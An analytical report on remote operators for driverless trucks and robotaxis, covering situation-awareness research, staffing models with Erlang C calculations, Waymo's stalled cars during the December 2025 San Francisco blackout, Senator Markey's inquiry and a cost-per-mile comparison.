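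People grasp the gist of a picture in a fraction of a second, but they need much longer to work out what the traffic in it is doing. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* brings together several experiments on this. In one, participants watched videos of a three-lane road. They needed 7 to 20 seconds to be able to reproduce the positions of the cars afterwards, and 20 seconds or more to judge the other cars' speed relative to their own. Other experiments found that drivers took about 8 seconds to become aware of a developing hazard and, in a simulator, about 12 seconds to feel safe enough to take the controls. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) give a similar figure, about 7 seconds, for drivers who have been looking away from the road.

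None of these experiments tested professional remote operators, who may well be faster, but the previous section's allowance of ten seconds for a fairly quick remote answer looks optimistic when the answer depends on moving traffic. Waymo's operators answer in "a matter of seconds" on average, which is plausible if most requests only require them to recognise something, such as a closed road. Deciding whether a long truck can get past a pickup before the next vehicle arrives takes longer, and an average across both kinds of request doesn't show the difference.

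British guidelines expect a remote operator to have the same situation awareness and response time as a safety driver taking over the controls. That is a hard standard for someone who was not already watching the vehicle. Mutzenich (2022), in *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, considers it inevitable that a remote operator will be less aware than a person in the vehicle.

### Remote driving on real streets

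Hans and Adamy provide some of the best evidence on remote driving, because their operators drove real cars in traffic. Between August 2023 and December 2024, 25 trainees drove 14,292 kilometres remotely in Las Vegas, with a safety driver in each car. They were training for paid work as remote drivers. They drove by day, in dry weather, on streets with speed limits of up to 35 miles an hour.

The safety drivers had to correct the trainees 183 times, or about once every 78 kilometres, not counting technical failures and other people's mistakes. Common errors included braking too late for a sign and reacting too late to another road user. Most of the errors (104) were minor, meaning the car would have broken a lesser traffic rule or made others react, though not with an emergency manoeuvre. Only two carried a significant chance of damage to the car.

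Braking was difficult because the trainees could not feel the car slow down. Of 19 remote drivers who answered a questionnaire, 11 called it challenging. One with a few hundred kilometres of experience found it hard to judge how much pressure to use when stopping. The drivers developed workarounds, such as lifting off the accelerator early or lining up a marker on the screen with the stop line. A loaded truck takes longer to stop than a small electric car, so the same misjudgement would matter more.

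Signal delay adds to the difficulty, especially when it varies. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites earlier findings that remote drivers cope better with small, steady delays than with highly variable ones, probably because they can learn to allow for a constant lag. A company that discloses only its median delay therefore leaves out important information about how much the delay varies. In a simulator study of remote operation with delay, *Operating in the Unknown* (2025) rated participants' performance as "good enough" but called for studies in real conditions.

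These weaknesses matter mainly for companies whose operators sometimes drive remotely, such as Kodiak and Tesla. Operators who only advise the vehicle can still misread a scene, but they cannot brake too late because they do not control the brakes.

### Watching all the time or answering when called

People who monitor continuously suffer from a *vigilance decrement*, which *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) defines as a falling likelihood of noticing rare but relevant events the longer a person watches. An alert avoids this problem for someone who only answers occasional requests, but that person has not been following the situation when the alert arrives.

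Operations centres can assign each operator a fixed set of trucks, so that the operator knows roughly what each has been doing but must spend hours watching. They can instead use a shared queue, which removes much of the watching but leaves operators without that context.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described both problems in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She was writing mainly about industrial plants, where designers automated the tasks they understood and left the rest to the operators. The operators therefore got the hardest cases while losing the daily practice that had made them skilled. They also had to monitor the automation for failures, although earlier experiments suggested that even a motivated person can't effectively watch a process in which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need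 help, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Driverless vehicles fit this argument quite well. As Motional's software got better at passing stationary obstacles, a larger share of its remote interactions involved other, perhaps stranger problems. But Bainbridge's operators each had one plant, while a remote operator may receive requests from many vehicles. With enough trucks, an operator could see more odd roadworks in a month than a truck driver sees in a year. This keeps operators in practice at giving advice, but gives them less practice with tools they rarely need, such as Waymo's function for moving slowly off a fast road.

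### Is a safety driver better at watching?

Sitting in the cab does not seem to keep people attentive. Railways have long used devices that make train drivers press a pedal or acknowledge a signal to show they are awake. According to *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue*, drivers learn to respond automatically and can keep responding correctly when their vigilance and situation awareness have declined. An expert quoted in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) warned against car designs that rely on a person to stay alert through long periods of passive supervision. This is one person's opinion, but it agrees with the railway evidence.

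The Las Vegas study, whose safety drivers caught 183 mistakes, is only weak evidence against this. The drivers were watching trainees, from whom they expected mistakes, and had to step in about once every three and a half hours of driving. An automated truck that is nearly ready to run with nobody aboard should need correcting far less often, which makes it much duller to watch. The count also excludes any mistakes the safety drivers missed.

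A safety driver has a clear advantage over a remote operator once something attracts their attention. They feel the truck swerve, have seen the road leading up to the problem, and can brake without waiting for a network. They also watch only one truck, and their own life may depend on it. But an operations centre can replace a tired operator during the shift, while nobody can relieve a safety driver who is halfway to El Paso. The safety driver is therefore probably better at reacting but not much better at staying alert for hours.

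A company that removes the safety driver therefore loses a watcher whose attention was already unreliable. Someone in an operations centre could restore some of the protection by watching the truck continuously, but they would be prone to the same lapses and would react later.

### Displays and alerts

Highlighting what the sensors have detected is among the better-supported remedies. In *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation on performance*, Schrank, Kaas and colleagues (2026) asked 37 ordinary drivers in a simulator to act as remote assistants to an automated vehicle at a busy city intersection, sometimes in fog. In some trials, boxes on the video marked relevant road users, which helped compensate for the fog. The boxes had also reduced collisions in an earlier experiment by Schrank and others, in which participants cleared a vehicle to turn left. In real fog, the boxes would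 be only as reliable as the sensors, and an operator who learns to look for boxes may overlook a person without one.

Schrank and colleagues also compared three views: the driver's, one from above and behind the vehicle, and one from directly overhead. The view affected how long participants took to decide, but the best view depended on the scenario. An overhead view makes distances easier to judge but objects harder to recognise. When a truck has to squeeze past a digger, an operator might want the driver's view to read a worker's gestures and the overhead view to check the trailer's clearance.

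Extra video feeds can make it harder to judge a situation. In one of Mutzenich's experiments, people who watched driving videos had poorer situation awareness when they also had a rear-view feed, which gave them another window to check. In another, participants made faster and more accurate choices when they watched 360-degree videos in a headset, which let them look around by turning their heads, than when they watched on a screen. Mutzenich also studied remote forklift operation, which is closer to industrial work, but the findings were qualitative.

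Wang and colleagues tested a vest that vibrates on the side danger is coming from. Eighteen postgraduate students and research staff used screens, the vest or both to monitor a simulated car as up to three other vehicles converged on it. On average, they rated their own awareness at 21.3 with screens alone, 23.7 with the vest alone and 25.5 with both. Their workload hardly changed.

Oddly, people felt more aware with the screens switched off than with the screens alone. The simulator had the position of every hazard and sent it to the vest, whereas a real truck can warn only about hazards it has detected. Self-ratings of awareness also tend to reflect confidence more than knowledge. The experiment did not test vigilance either, because a sound announced each hazard about ten seconds into the trial. It gives some reason to try vibration in an operations centre but does not justify relying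 on it.

Alerts can also keep operators from intervening too early. Bogg and Birrell, in *How a Visual Alert Reduced Unnecessary Human Intervention in an Automated Vehicle*, tested a display with a timer that ran whenever a vehicle was stationary and an alert that appeared after 10 seconds. People made fewer unnecessary interventions with the alert, presumably because it reassured them that a short stop was normal. But an alert triggered by stopping doesn't help when a truck drives the wrong way without stopping.

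A warning before the truck reaches the problem would give the operator time to understand the situation. Rudin and colleagues suggest keeping a database of places where trucks often get stuck and prompting an operator to look at each truck as it approaches one. In a flight simulation they cite, pilots preferred to be warned of a conflict with another aircraft 10 minutes ahead rather than 6, although warning too early produces more false alarms. The approach seems well suited to trucks that run the same few routes every day, but Rudin and colleagues did not test it on vehicles.

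A short replay could also supply some of the missing history. The evidence is indirect. In the experiments with videos of different lengths, people who had seen more of a scene could reproduce it better. But a 15-second replay would delay the operator by 15 seconds, and playing it faster would distort speed, which people already find hardest to judge. Replays therefore suit a truck waiting on a wide shoulder better than one blocking a lane.

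### Breaks, training and experienced drivers

Rudin and colleagues recommend breaks and side tasks to keep staff attentive, which matters on 12-hour shifts like Aurora's. Their advice comes from other industries, and they do not report a trial with remote operators. Side tasks can also slow people's responses. In the experiments on drivers taking over partly automated cars, using a handheld device added an average of 1.33 seconds to takeover time, while a hands-free visual task added 0.29 seconds. If remote operators respond similarly, a company could reasonably ban phones but let operators review old cases on a workstation screen.

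The evidence for training is stronger, at least for remote driving. In Las Vegas, the safety drivers' corrections fell steeply over a trainee's first 400 kilometres and then levelled off. Some of the fall may have come from safety drivers learning to trust a trainee and waiting longer before stepping in. But drivers with more than 500 kilometres' experience also had a different pattern of harsh braking, which the car's instruments recorded independently of the safety driver. Hans works for Vay, which developed the system.

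Practice on ordinary streets does not prepare operators for events that almost never happen. Bainbridge recommended simulators for this, and Rudin and colleagues suggest recreating real cases in which operators felt unsure. Rudin and colleagues also want operators to learn particular areas, as airline dispatchers do, so that they recognise a difficult junction when a request arrives. A trucking company could do this more easily than a robotaxi company because it runs only a handful of routes instead of covering whole cities.

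Retired truck drivers know how a trailer behaves and what roadworks usually look like, which could help them as remote operators, but their age may count against them. According to *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, situation awareness is highest in experienced, middle-aged drivers and lower in both younger and older ones. Retired drivers would also need practice at the remote controls. Every trainee in Las Vegas had at least two years' experience of conventional driving, yet most of their improvement came over several hundred kilometres of remote driving.

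## How many vehicles can one operator support?

How many vehicles one remote operator can support depends on how often the vehicles request help, how long each request takes and how long a vehicle can safely wait for an answer. Companies can change all three. McNamara told Senator Markey that Waymo's cars request help less often per mile than they used to, so the company does not expect its staff to grow in proportion to its mileage. An interaction typically lasts seconds, though trucks may need longer. How long a truck can wait depends on where it has stopped.

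### Assigned vehicles or a shared queue

Rudin and colleagues expect a centre to need more staff if it assigns each operator a fixed set of vehicles, because a person can keep track of only a limited number of vehicles at once. Operators who share a queue can support a larger fleet. Some centres could combine the two approaches by giving a small team its own vehicles and queue.

A queue also wastes less of the operators' time. With fixed sets, one operator may have three trucks waiting while a colleague has none.

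Call centres estimate waiting times with the *Erlang C* formula, which also suits an operations centre with a shared queue. It uses the number of operators on duty (N), the average time a request takes (H) and the workload (A), which is the number of requests per hour multiplied by the hours each one takes. A workload of 2.5 would keep two and a half people constantly busy.

The chance that a request finds every operator busy is:

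C = Q ÷ (1 + A + A²/2! + … + Aᴺ⁻¹/(N − 1)! + Q), where Q = (Aᴺ/N!) × N/(N − A)

(N! means all the whole numbers from 1 to N multiplied together.) The terms before the last Q represent the cases in which no operator is busy, one is busy, and so on up to all but one. Q represents the cases in which all of them are. The average wait is then:

W = C × H ÷ (N − A)

N − A is the centre's spare capacity. As it shrinks towards zero, the wait grows without limit.

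The formula assumes that requests arrive randomly and independently, that the time needed to handle each one varies a good deal, and that every vehicle waits for an answer. Waymo's cars resolve most requests themselves before anyone replies, so the formula would overestimate their waits.

### An invented example: 200 trucks

As an invented example, suppose a company has 200 driverless trucks on the road. Each truck requests help once every four hours on average, and each request takes an operator three minutes. The operators then receive 50 requests an hour, which take 150 minutes to handle. That is enough work to fully occupy 2.5 operators.

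| Operators on duty | Trucks per operator | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67 | 83% | 4 minutes |
| 4 | 50 | 63% | 38 seconds |
| 5 | 40 | 50% | 9 seconds |
| 6 | 33 | 42% | 2 seconds |

Three operators can do the work, but trucks wait an average of four minutes. Five operators reduce the average wait to 9 seconds, although each is idle half the time. Going from five operators to three to reduce that idle time would make the average wait about 27 times as long.

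With five operators, the average wait is short because about seven requests in eight get an operator immediately. The rest wait 72 seconds on average, and roughly three trucks an hour wait more than a minute.

If the same five operators each had their own 40 trucks, the average wait would rise from 9 seconds to 3 minutes, because nobody could take over a busy colleague's requests.

Larger fleets can also have more trucks per operator without longer waits for help. With 400 trucks, eight operators (50 trucks each) would keep the average wait to about 10 seconds. A company with 20 trucks would need two operators (ten trucks each), because a single operator would leave trucks waiting a minute on average. A low ratio of trucks to operators may therefore reflect a small fleet more than a weak driving system.

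A remote operations centre must employ many more people than it has on duty at any one time. On Aurora's shift pattern, five workstations need at least 20 employees, or one employee for every ten trucks. Breaks increase the number of staff needed. May Mobility's operators take 80 minutes of breaks in a working day of 8.25 hours, so a centre with the same policy needs about six people on shift to keep five workstations staffed.

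### When many trucks ask at once

Suppose a storm hits and 100 of the 200 trucks request help at the same moment. Five operators, each taking three minutes per request, need an hour to handle them all. The average truck waits nearly half an hour for an operator, even if the other 100 trucks request no help in the meantime. Erlang C cannot predict this because it assumes that requests arrive independently, whereas a storm causes many at once.

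To answer all 100 within six minutes, the company would need 50 operators, or one for every four trucks. On an ordinary day they would be busy 5% of the time. The number of operators a company needs therefore depends on surges rather than average demand, and staffing for surges would use up much of what it saves on drivers' wages.

A company can avoid some of this cost if its trucks need less help in a surge. It can take trucks off the road before a forecast storm, or make sure they can wait where they cause no harm. Zoox monitors how busy its operators are in real time and, if necessary, brings in more operators, moves work to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available. Marking a closed road as an area to avoid also prevents repeated requests for help.

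Truck fleets may be more prone than robotaxi fleets to surges in demand for operators, because trucks use fewer roads. Ice on Interstate 45 could affect every truck between Dallas and Houston within the same hour.

### Published ratios and what they count

Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time in February 2026 and a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, according to McNamara. That is about 43 cars per agent. This ratio, which Waymo doesn't publish, probably overstates how many cars an agent supports, because some of the 3,000 will have been charging, in for repair or parked. The 70 agents appear to include the specialists who deal with collisions and the police.

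Waymo's cars drove more than 4 million miles a week, or about 340 miles for every hour that an agent was on duty. If trucks needed as much help per mile, one agent could support only about six trucks moving at 60 miles an hour. Highways should produce fewer requests per mile than city streets, but truck companies have not published figures showing how many fewer.

| Operation | Vehicles per person | What the figure counts |
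|---|---|---|
| Waymo, February 2026 | About 43 | The whole fleet, divided by the agents on duty worldwide |
| Rio Tinto's iron ore mines | About 25 | Haul trucks per controller, leaving out pit patrollers and other field staff |
| Brønnøy Kalk's quarry | 7 | All the trucks, divided by one loader operator, leaving out any Volvo staff who help |
| Einride, 2019 | 10 | A target |

Mine controllers also direct traffic, so their ratio measures a different job from remote assistance.

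IEEE Spectrum's *Self-Driving Trucks Will Always Need People* reported in March 2019 that Einride's chief executive, Robert Falck, wanted to reach ten vehicles per person, a target that is now mainly of historical interest. Einride was then testing electric trucks between two warehouses in Sweden, and a person had to take over by remote control in roughly 10% of the tests. That figure does not imply that one person could support ten trucks, because a remote driver can only drive one at a time. If ten trucks each needed a remote driver for a tenth of the time, they would keep one driver busy all day, and a truck would often need help while the driver was busy with another. To reach its target, Einride would have had to make takeovers shorter or less frequent.

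### A real surge: San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an agent to confirm it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog, and the resulting delays added to the congestion. Waymo paused its service, had the cars pull over and returned them to its depots in waves.

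In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo counted 829 cars that had operated in the area affected by the power outage between noon and 11 pm. It explained that the cars wait at an intersection until an agent has dealt with their request. Wang (2026) reports in *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it probably counted stoppages as cars. People had to retrieve cars on at least 63 occasions, and one car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.

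The backlog also affected the phone line for emergency crews, so staff who might have helped them move a stalled car were hardest to reach when the most cars had stalled. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called the line 31 times in all.

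It is less clear that Waymo had too few agents. Spread evenly over eleven hours, 1,600 stoppages come to about 145 an hour. If 70 agents were on duty and each request took three minutes, they could have answered 1,400 an hour. The cars must also have made many requests that did not lead to a long stop, and the agents had other cities to support. Even so, the requests probably came in short bursts or took much longer than usual. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, so some cars may not have been able to reach an agent. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

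A timeline of requests and answers would help to settle how many vehicles one operator can support. When state regulators asked for one in January 2026, Waymo's representative declined, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). At a city hearing in March, the company also declined to give its ratio of operators to vehicles or say how long its cars had blocked traffic.

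The order in which agents answered may have mattered too. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. An agent who takes requests in order of arrival may clear a car to proceed while the one in front of it is still waiting for an answer. Waymo told the March hearing that it had since created a system to prioritise problems.

Waymo's main remedy is to reduce the number of confirmation requests. With a software update, the cars receive information about local power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". This costs much less than keeping extra agents on duty. But Waymo had introduced the requests as a precaution, so the cars now have to make the right decision more often without an agent's confirmation. The update also does not reduce a surge in requests with a different cause, such as an earthquake.

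Regulators could require companies to rehearse such emergencies. Matthew Wansley, a law professor, and his co-authors proposed this in a paper two months before the power cut, according to Smart Cities Dive. A trucking company could rehearse a storm in simulation and measure how long the last truck waits.

### Senator Markey's inquiry

On 3 February 2026 Senator Markey wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox with 14 questions about their remote operators. He asked what the operators may do, whether they ever drive, how many there are and where they work. He also asked about delays, licences, background checks, drugs and alcohol, cybersecurity, record-keeping, training and fatigue, and about any crash or near miss that remote assistance had contributed to. Two of the questions directly concern staffing. In one, he asked how often vehicles receive help and how often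 that help changes what they do. In the other, he requested internal policies, including ratios of operators to vehicles.

All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned replied, and his staff then sent follow-up questions. His office published the results in March in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). No company disclosed how often its vehicles need help, and none gave a ratio of vehicles to operators. Only Waymo said how many operators it has on duty. May Mobility said only that it employs "a relatively small number".

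The companies were more open on other questions. Only Waymo uses operators outside the United States. About half of its agents work in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. Only Tesla said its operators can drive a vehicle remotely. In follow-up answers, May Mobility gave a worst-case signal delay of 500 milliseconds and Zoox gave 333 milliseconds, while Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

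Every company said its vehicles would reject dangerous advice. Markey's staff cite a federal investigation that found a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from an operator. One case doesn't show how often the onboard check fails.

The companies gave several reasons for not disclosing how often their vehicles need help. McNamara wrote that the figures would give competitors insight into Waymo's engineering progress and growth plans. He added that the raw number is a poor measure of how well the system drives, since the cars resolve most requests themselves. Tesla also cited trade secrets. May Mobility argued that comparisons could mislead because its rate changes constantly and companies count requests differently. Nuro said that a detailed public answer could expose security weaknesses, compromise privacy or reveal confidential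 information. Aurora offered only a private briefing.

Like the engineering professor Missy Cummings, Markey's staff reply that vehicles that often need human guidance are less autonomous than their makers claim. They add that the public should know how often the vehicles need this guidance.

Rudin and colleagues give the companies some support on this point, advising against judging performance by the number of requests. They imagine two fleets of identical vehicles. One requests permission whenever it has to cross a double yellow line to pass a stopped car, while the other, after extensive testing, crosses without asking. The first fleet makes far more requests, although both drive equally well, and it may even be safer.

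How often vehicles request help is one of the three figures needed to work out whether a centre has enough staff. Companies can protect trade secrets by giving the figures to a regulator in confidence, so secrecy does not justify withholding them from everyone.

On 31 March Markey (2026) wrote to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, calling for oversight. A bill he had introduced in January would make companies report unplanned stoppages and miles driven, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The reports would not cover the requests he had asked about, but stoppages per mile are easier to compare between companies.

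### MITRE's advice on staffing and what to measure

Rudin and colleagues, who studied operations centres for MITRE, want each company to work out and test its own ratio for every role, including handling incidents and talking to customers. They describe two ways to do this but do not recommend any particular ratio.

The first method starts with the operator's workload. A company measures how much thinking, looking, listening, talking and physical effort the job requires, and what share of the time the combined load is too much for one person. It then reduces the number of vehicles per operator until the risk from overload is acceptable. Rudin and colleagues take this method from a study of whether one person could supervise 100 robots of different kinds.

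The second method is to set the ratio by testing. American regulators let commercial drone companies propose their own ratio of aircraft to pilots if tests show that it works across the full range of weather, routes and distances. An operations centre could similarly add vehicles until something goes wrong, then set its ratio close to that point. This method is simpler, but the ratio is only as reliable as the tests. If they cover only ordinary days, a ratio set close to the limit leaves almost no margin for a power cut or a storm.

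Some evidence from hospitals suggests that giving staff too much work can harm patients. In one study that Rudin and colleagues cite, having eight patients per nurse was the cheapest arrangement but had the highest death rate, while lower ratios saved lives but cost more. In another, of intensive care, survival fell significantly when a score for the nurses' workload rose above 52 points. Helping stopped trucks differs from caring for patients, but the second study suggests that an operator's workload matters more than the number of vehicles they supervise.

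Rudin and colleagues also recommend floating staff, trained in several roles, who can move to whichever team is busiest. They suggest that a centre with enough of them may not have to change its ratios when demand rises. That seems right for a busy afternoon, but in the invented storm the company would need 45 extra operators within minutes, far more than a floating team could reasonably supply.

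To judge whether a centre is working, they propose ten measurements, adjusted for miles driven, fleet size or the number of operators:

- how long vehicles that stop unexpectedly in the road wait before they move or someone recovers them
- how often a field crew has to go out to a vehicle
- how often a vehicle disrupts emergency crews
- collisions in which a remote operator was involved immediately beforehand
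- how often operators have to order a vehicle to stop safely
- how long it takes to tell the fleet about an area to avoid
- how often vehicles enter such an area anyway
- repeats of problems that the company had already identified
- hours in which the operations centre is out of action
- hours in which the fleet is out of action

The first measure is the most useful for staffing because it includes both the wait for an operator and the time needed to fix the problem. Rudin and colleagues prefer to report the whole range of waiting times instead of counting stops above a threshold such as two minutes. For example, San Francisco knows that Waymo's cars stopped nearly 1,600 times for at least two minutes, but it can't tell from that count which stops lasted three minutes and which lasted an hour.

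## How does removing the safety driver change costs and earnings?

An automated truck with a safety driver usually costs more to run than an ordinary truck, because its owner pays for the technology as well as the driver's wage. The owner starts to save only when nobody has to be aboard. After that, the cost per mile depends only slightly on how many trucks each remote operator supports and much more on how many miles each truck drives.

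### The cost of a mile

A simple model has three terms:

cost per mile = (truck cost + autonomy cost, per year) ÷ miles per year + fuel and upkeep per mile + people per mile

The American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI), the trucking industry's research organisation, collects carriers' costs every year. ATRI (2026) put the average for 2025 at $2.336 a mile, the highest it has reported. According to FleetOwner's *Trucking operational costs hit record $2.336 per mile, ATRI reports*, the driver's wages and benefits came to $1.028, the truck and trailer to about 40 cents, and fuel, repairs, tyres, insurance, tolls and permits to the other 90 cents. The average truck covered 85,991 miles, so its driver cost roughly $88,000 over the year, and the truck and trailer about $35,000.

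The cost of autonomy is much less certain. The table uses an invented $50,000 a year per truck for sensors, computers, backup brakes and steering, software and maps. For the truck with nobody aboard, it also includes the pay of one remote operator and one field worker for every ten moving trucks, at an invented $35 an hour each, and uses an assumed average speed of 50 miles an hour. All three trucks drive the average mileage.

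| Cents per mile | Human driver | Automated, with a safety driver | Nobody aboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck and trailer | 40.4 | 40.4 | 40.4 |
| Autonomy | 0 | 58.1 | 58.1 |
| Fuel, upkeep, insurance and tolls | 90.4 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| People | 102.8 | 102.8 | 14.0 |
| Total | 233.6 | 291.7 | 202.9 |

With a safety driver, the automated truck costs a quarter more than the ordinary one, but with nobody aboard it costs 13% less. That saving depends heavily on the invented figure of $50,000 a year for autonomy. At this mileage, autonomy could cost up to about $76,000 a year before the truck with nobody aboard became more expensive than the ordinary one. With a safety driver, any spending on autonomy adds to the total unless the system saves fuel or prevents expensive crashes.

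The national average may also overstate the savings a little. Trucks cost the least to run in the South-Central United States, at $2.23 a mile, and that region presumably includes Texas, where most of the driverless trucks operate.

### Why the first few trucks per operator matter most

A person aboard who earns $35 an hour costs 70 cents a mile when the truck travels at 50 miles an hour. ATRI's figure of a dollar a mile is higher, partly because it includes benefits. A remote operator who watched one truck at the same wage would cost the same. The cost would fall to 7 cents a mile per truck if the operator watched ten trucks, and to 1.75 cents with forty.

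Increasing the number of trucks per person from one to ten saves 63 cents a mile. Going from ten to forty saves only another 5.25 cents, and any increase beyond forty can save at most 1.75 cents more.

Assigning still more trucks to each operator can lose money. In the earlier example of 200 trucks, cutting the operators from five to three raised the average wait for help from 9 seconds to 4 minutes. The cut would save about 0.7 cents a mile in wages. But each truck requested help every four hours, so it would spend about 1.6% of its time waiting. The truck and its autonomy cost about 98 cents a mile in the table, and spreading that cost over 1.6% fewer miles adds about 1.6 cents a mile, more than twice the saving. This assumes the truck would otherwise have been working during those minutes.

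Even generous staffing of one operator for every four trucks, enough to respond to the example's storm within six minutes, would cost only 17.5 cents a mile. That is a quarter of the cost of a person aboard, though still a noticeable expense for a company with thin margins.

### More hours on the road

Under the federal rule summarised by the Washington State Patrol (2021), American truckers may drive for up to 11 hours in a shift after 10 consecutive hours off duty. They also may not drive after 60 hours on duty in seven days, or 70 in eight if their company operates every day, according to FindLaw's *Maximum driving time for property-carrying vehicles*.

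On the 15-hour run from Fort Worth to Phoenix, a lone driver would drive for 11 hours, rest for 10 and drive for another 4, for a total of 25 hours. A truck that needs no rest takes 15 hours, or 40% less. Overdrive reports Aurora's claim that its system will cut transit times in half, which is somewhat more than the 40% calculated here.

The limits apply to drivers, however, not trucks, so carriers can already keep a truck moving by having two drivers take turns or a relay of drivers each take one stretch. They mostly don't do this because they would have to pay and organise the extra people. Removing the driver makes the extra hours cheaper.

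Volvo Autonomous Solutions told investors that the most important effect of driverless trucks is "doubling asset utilization", according to FreightWaves. Utilisation is the share of the day or year in which a vehicle does paid or productive work. Aurora and Detmar Logistics plan to have Aurora's trucks haul sand for more than 20 hours a day on a 60-mile route, mostly on Interstate 20, as MarketBeat reported from an Aurora earnings call.

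A driverless truck working for 20 hours spends part of that time loading, unloading and queuing, and it waits as long at a busy well as any other truck. At 50 miles an hour, the driving for a round trip on that route takes 2.4 hours. If loading and unloading take half an hour each, the truck can make nearly six round trips in 20 hours and cover about 700 miles. If queues stretch each stop to 90 minutes, it makes fewer than four trips and covers about 440 miles.

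The average American truck covers 85,991 miles a year, which at 50 miles an hour is less than five hours of driving a day, well below the legal limit. Some of the remaining time goes on loading, repairs and weekends, and some on waiting for work. ATRI's *Analysis of the Operational Costs of Trucking* (2026) reports that carriers left a significant number of trucks parked in 2025 because there was too little freight. Freight rates rose in early 2026, but largely because the industry had shrunk, not because customers had more to ship. A carrier with parked trucks gains little from trucks that can work all night. The doubling is more plausible on a few busy routes with steady freight in both directions, which is where developers are starting.

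Longer operating hours also leave less time for maintenance, so the doubling depends on quick repairs from service networks such as Volvo's. Bad weather also reduces the extra hours.

The evidence from working fleets is mixed. Asianet Newsable's *Aurora’s Driverless Ambition Meets Wall Street Shrug* reports Aurora's claim that its trucks average more than 225,000 miles a year, or about 616 miles a day, over twice as far as a typical truck. But Aurora's whole fleet seems to have covered only about 600 driverless miles a day over the summer of 2026, less than the claimed average for a single truck. The claim must therefore include miles with a safety driver aboard, or describe trucks only on their busier days.

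Kodiak was paid for about 18,000 driverless hours in the third quarter, or about five and a half hours a day for each truck delivered. That is barely more than the average American truck spends driving, and the paid hours may include some loading. Some of Kodiak's trucks were new, so the figure could well rise, but it is a reason not to assume that a driverless truck will work around the clock.

If a company doubled the mileage, the truck with nobody aboard in the table would cost about $1.54 a mile instead of $2.03, because the yearly cost would be spread over twice as many miles. This is a best case, since a truck that drives twice as far wears out sooner, which raises its yearly cost. If the truck and trailer wear out entirely by mileage and only the autonomy cost is fixed per year, the total is about $1.74. Asianet Newsable reports that Aurora built its second-generation equipment to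 last a million miles. A truck would reach that in under four and a half years at 225,000 miles a year, but would take more than eleven at the average mileage, by which time the equipment would probably be obsolete. Driving more miles therefore helps most with the cost of the autonomy equipment, which loses value more with age than with distance.

### Do driving-hour limits apply to an observer?

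An observer must still be paid, but Aurora reads the rules to mean that the truck need not stop when a driver's hours would run out. John Sova, a specialist at the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, an association of truck inspectors and industry representatives, also told Overdrive that the limits on driving hours would cover a safety driver but not an observer, who does not interact with the vehicle.

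Some of the rules still apply to observers. Aurora says their time counts as "on duty" because they hold commercial licences. The federal definition, which J. J. Keller reprints, includes nearly all time in a commercial vehicle, apart from rest in a parked truck or a sleeper berth and, in some cases, up to three hours in the passenger seat. An observer's time therefore counts towards the weekly limit of 60 or 70 hours. Someone who has passed that limit may ride in the truck but not drive it, so an observer could continue to Phoenix but could not legally drive the truck home if its automated system failed.

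These are interpretations of rules that regulators wrote for human drivers. A proposed federal rule on driverless trucks could change how such rules, including those on hours of service, apply. Heavy Duty Trucking reports that the regulator scheduled it for August 2026 but missed that date.

### The costs that replace the driver

Field work could easily cost more than remote operators, the most visible of the new costs. The table's 7 cents a mile for field workers is what a company would pay to send two people on a five-hour round trip once every 5,000 miles. If a truck needed such a visit only every 50,000 miles, the cost would fall to 0.7 cents a mile. A company may therefore save more on staffing by preventing breakdowns than by giving each remote operator more trucks.

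ATRI's repair figure of 21.5 cents a mile includes roadside service but not towing and recovery. A driverless truck will probably need both more often, because nobody aboard can tighten a strap, reset a switch or drive a faulty truck slowly to the next exit. Some faults cause little delay. *Autonomous trucking company Aurora looks to accelerate toward profitability*, Formosa Deportiva's repost of a CNBC report, describes a ride that CNBC's Phil LeBeau took with Aurora's chief executive. The truck left the highway for less than a minute to reset hazard lights that had come on for no known reason.

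Inspection also becomes a separate job. A driver normally checks the truck before leaving, and the driver's wage already covers that work. Heavy Duty Trucking describes a proposal to replace some roadside inspections of driverless trucks with confirmation of an enhanced check before departure and electronic data on brakes, lights and tyres. The carrier then has to train and pay people to make that check at every terminal. Sean Wu, chief executive of the shipping marketplace uShip, told CNBC that drivers also provide judgement, customer service and protection. Somebody at the warehouse will have to do part of that work, and the customer may have to pay for it.

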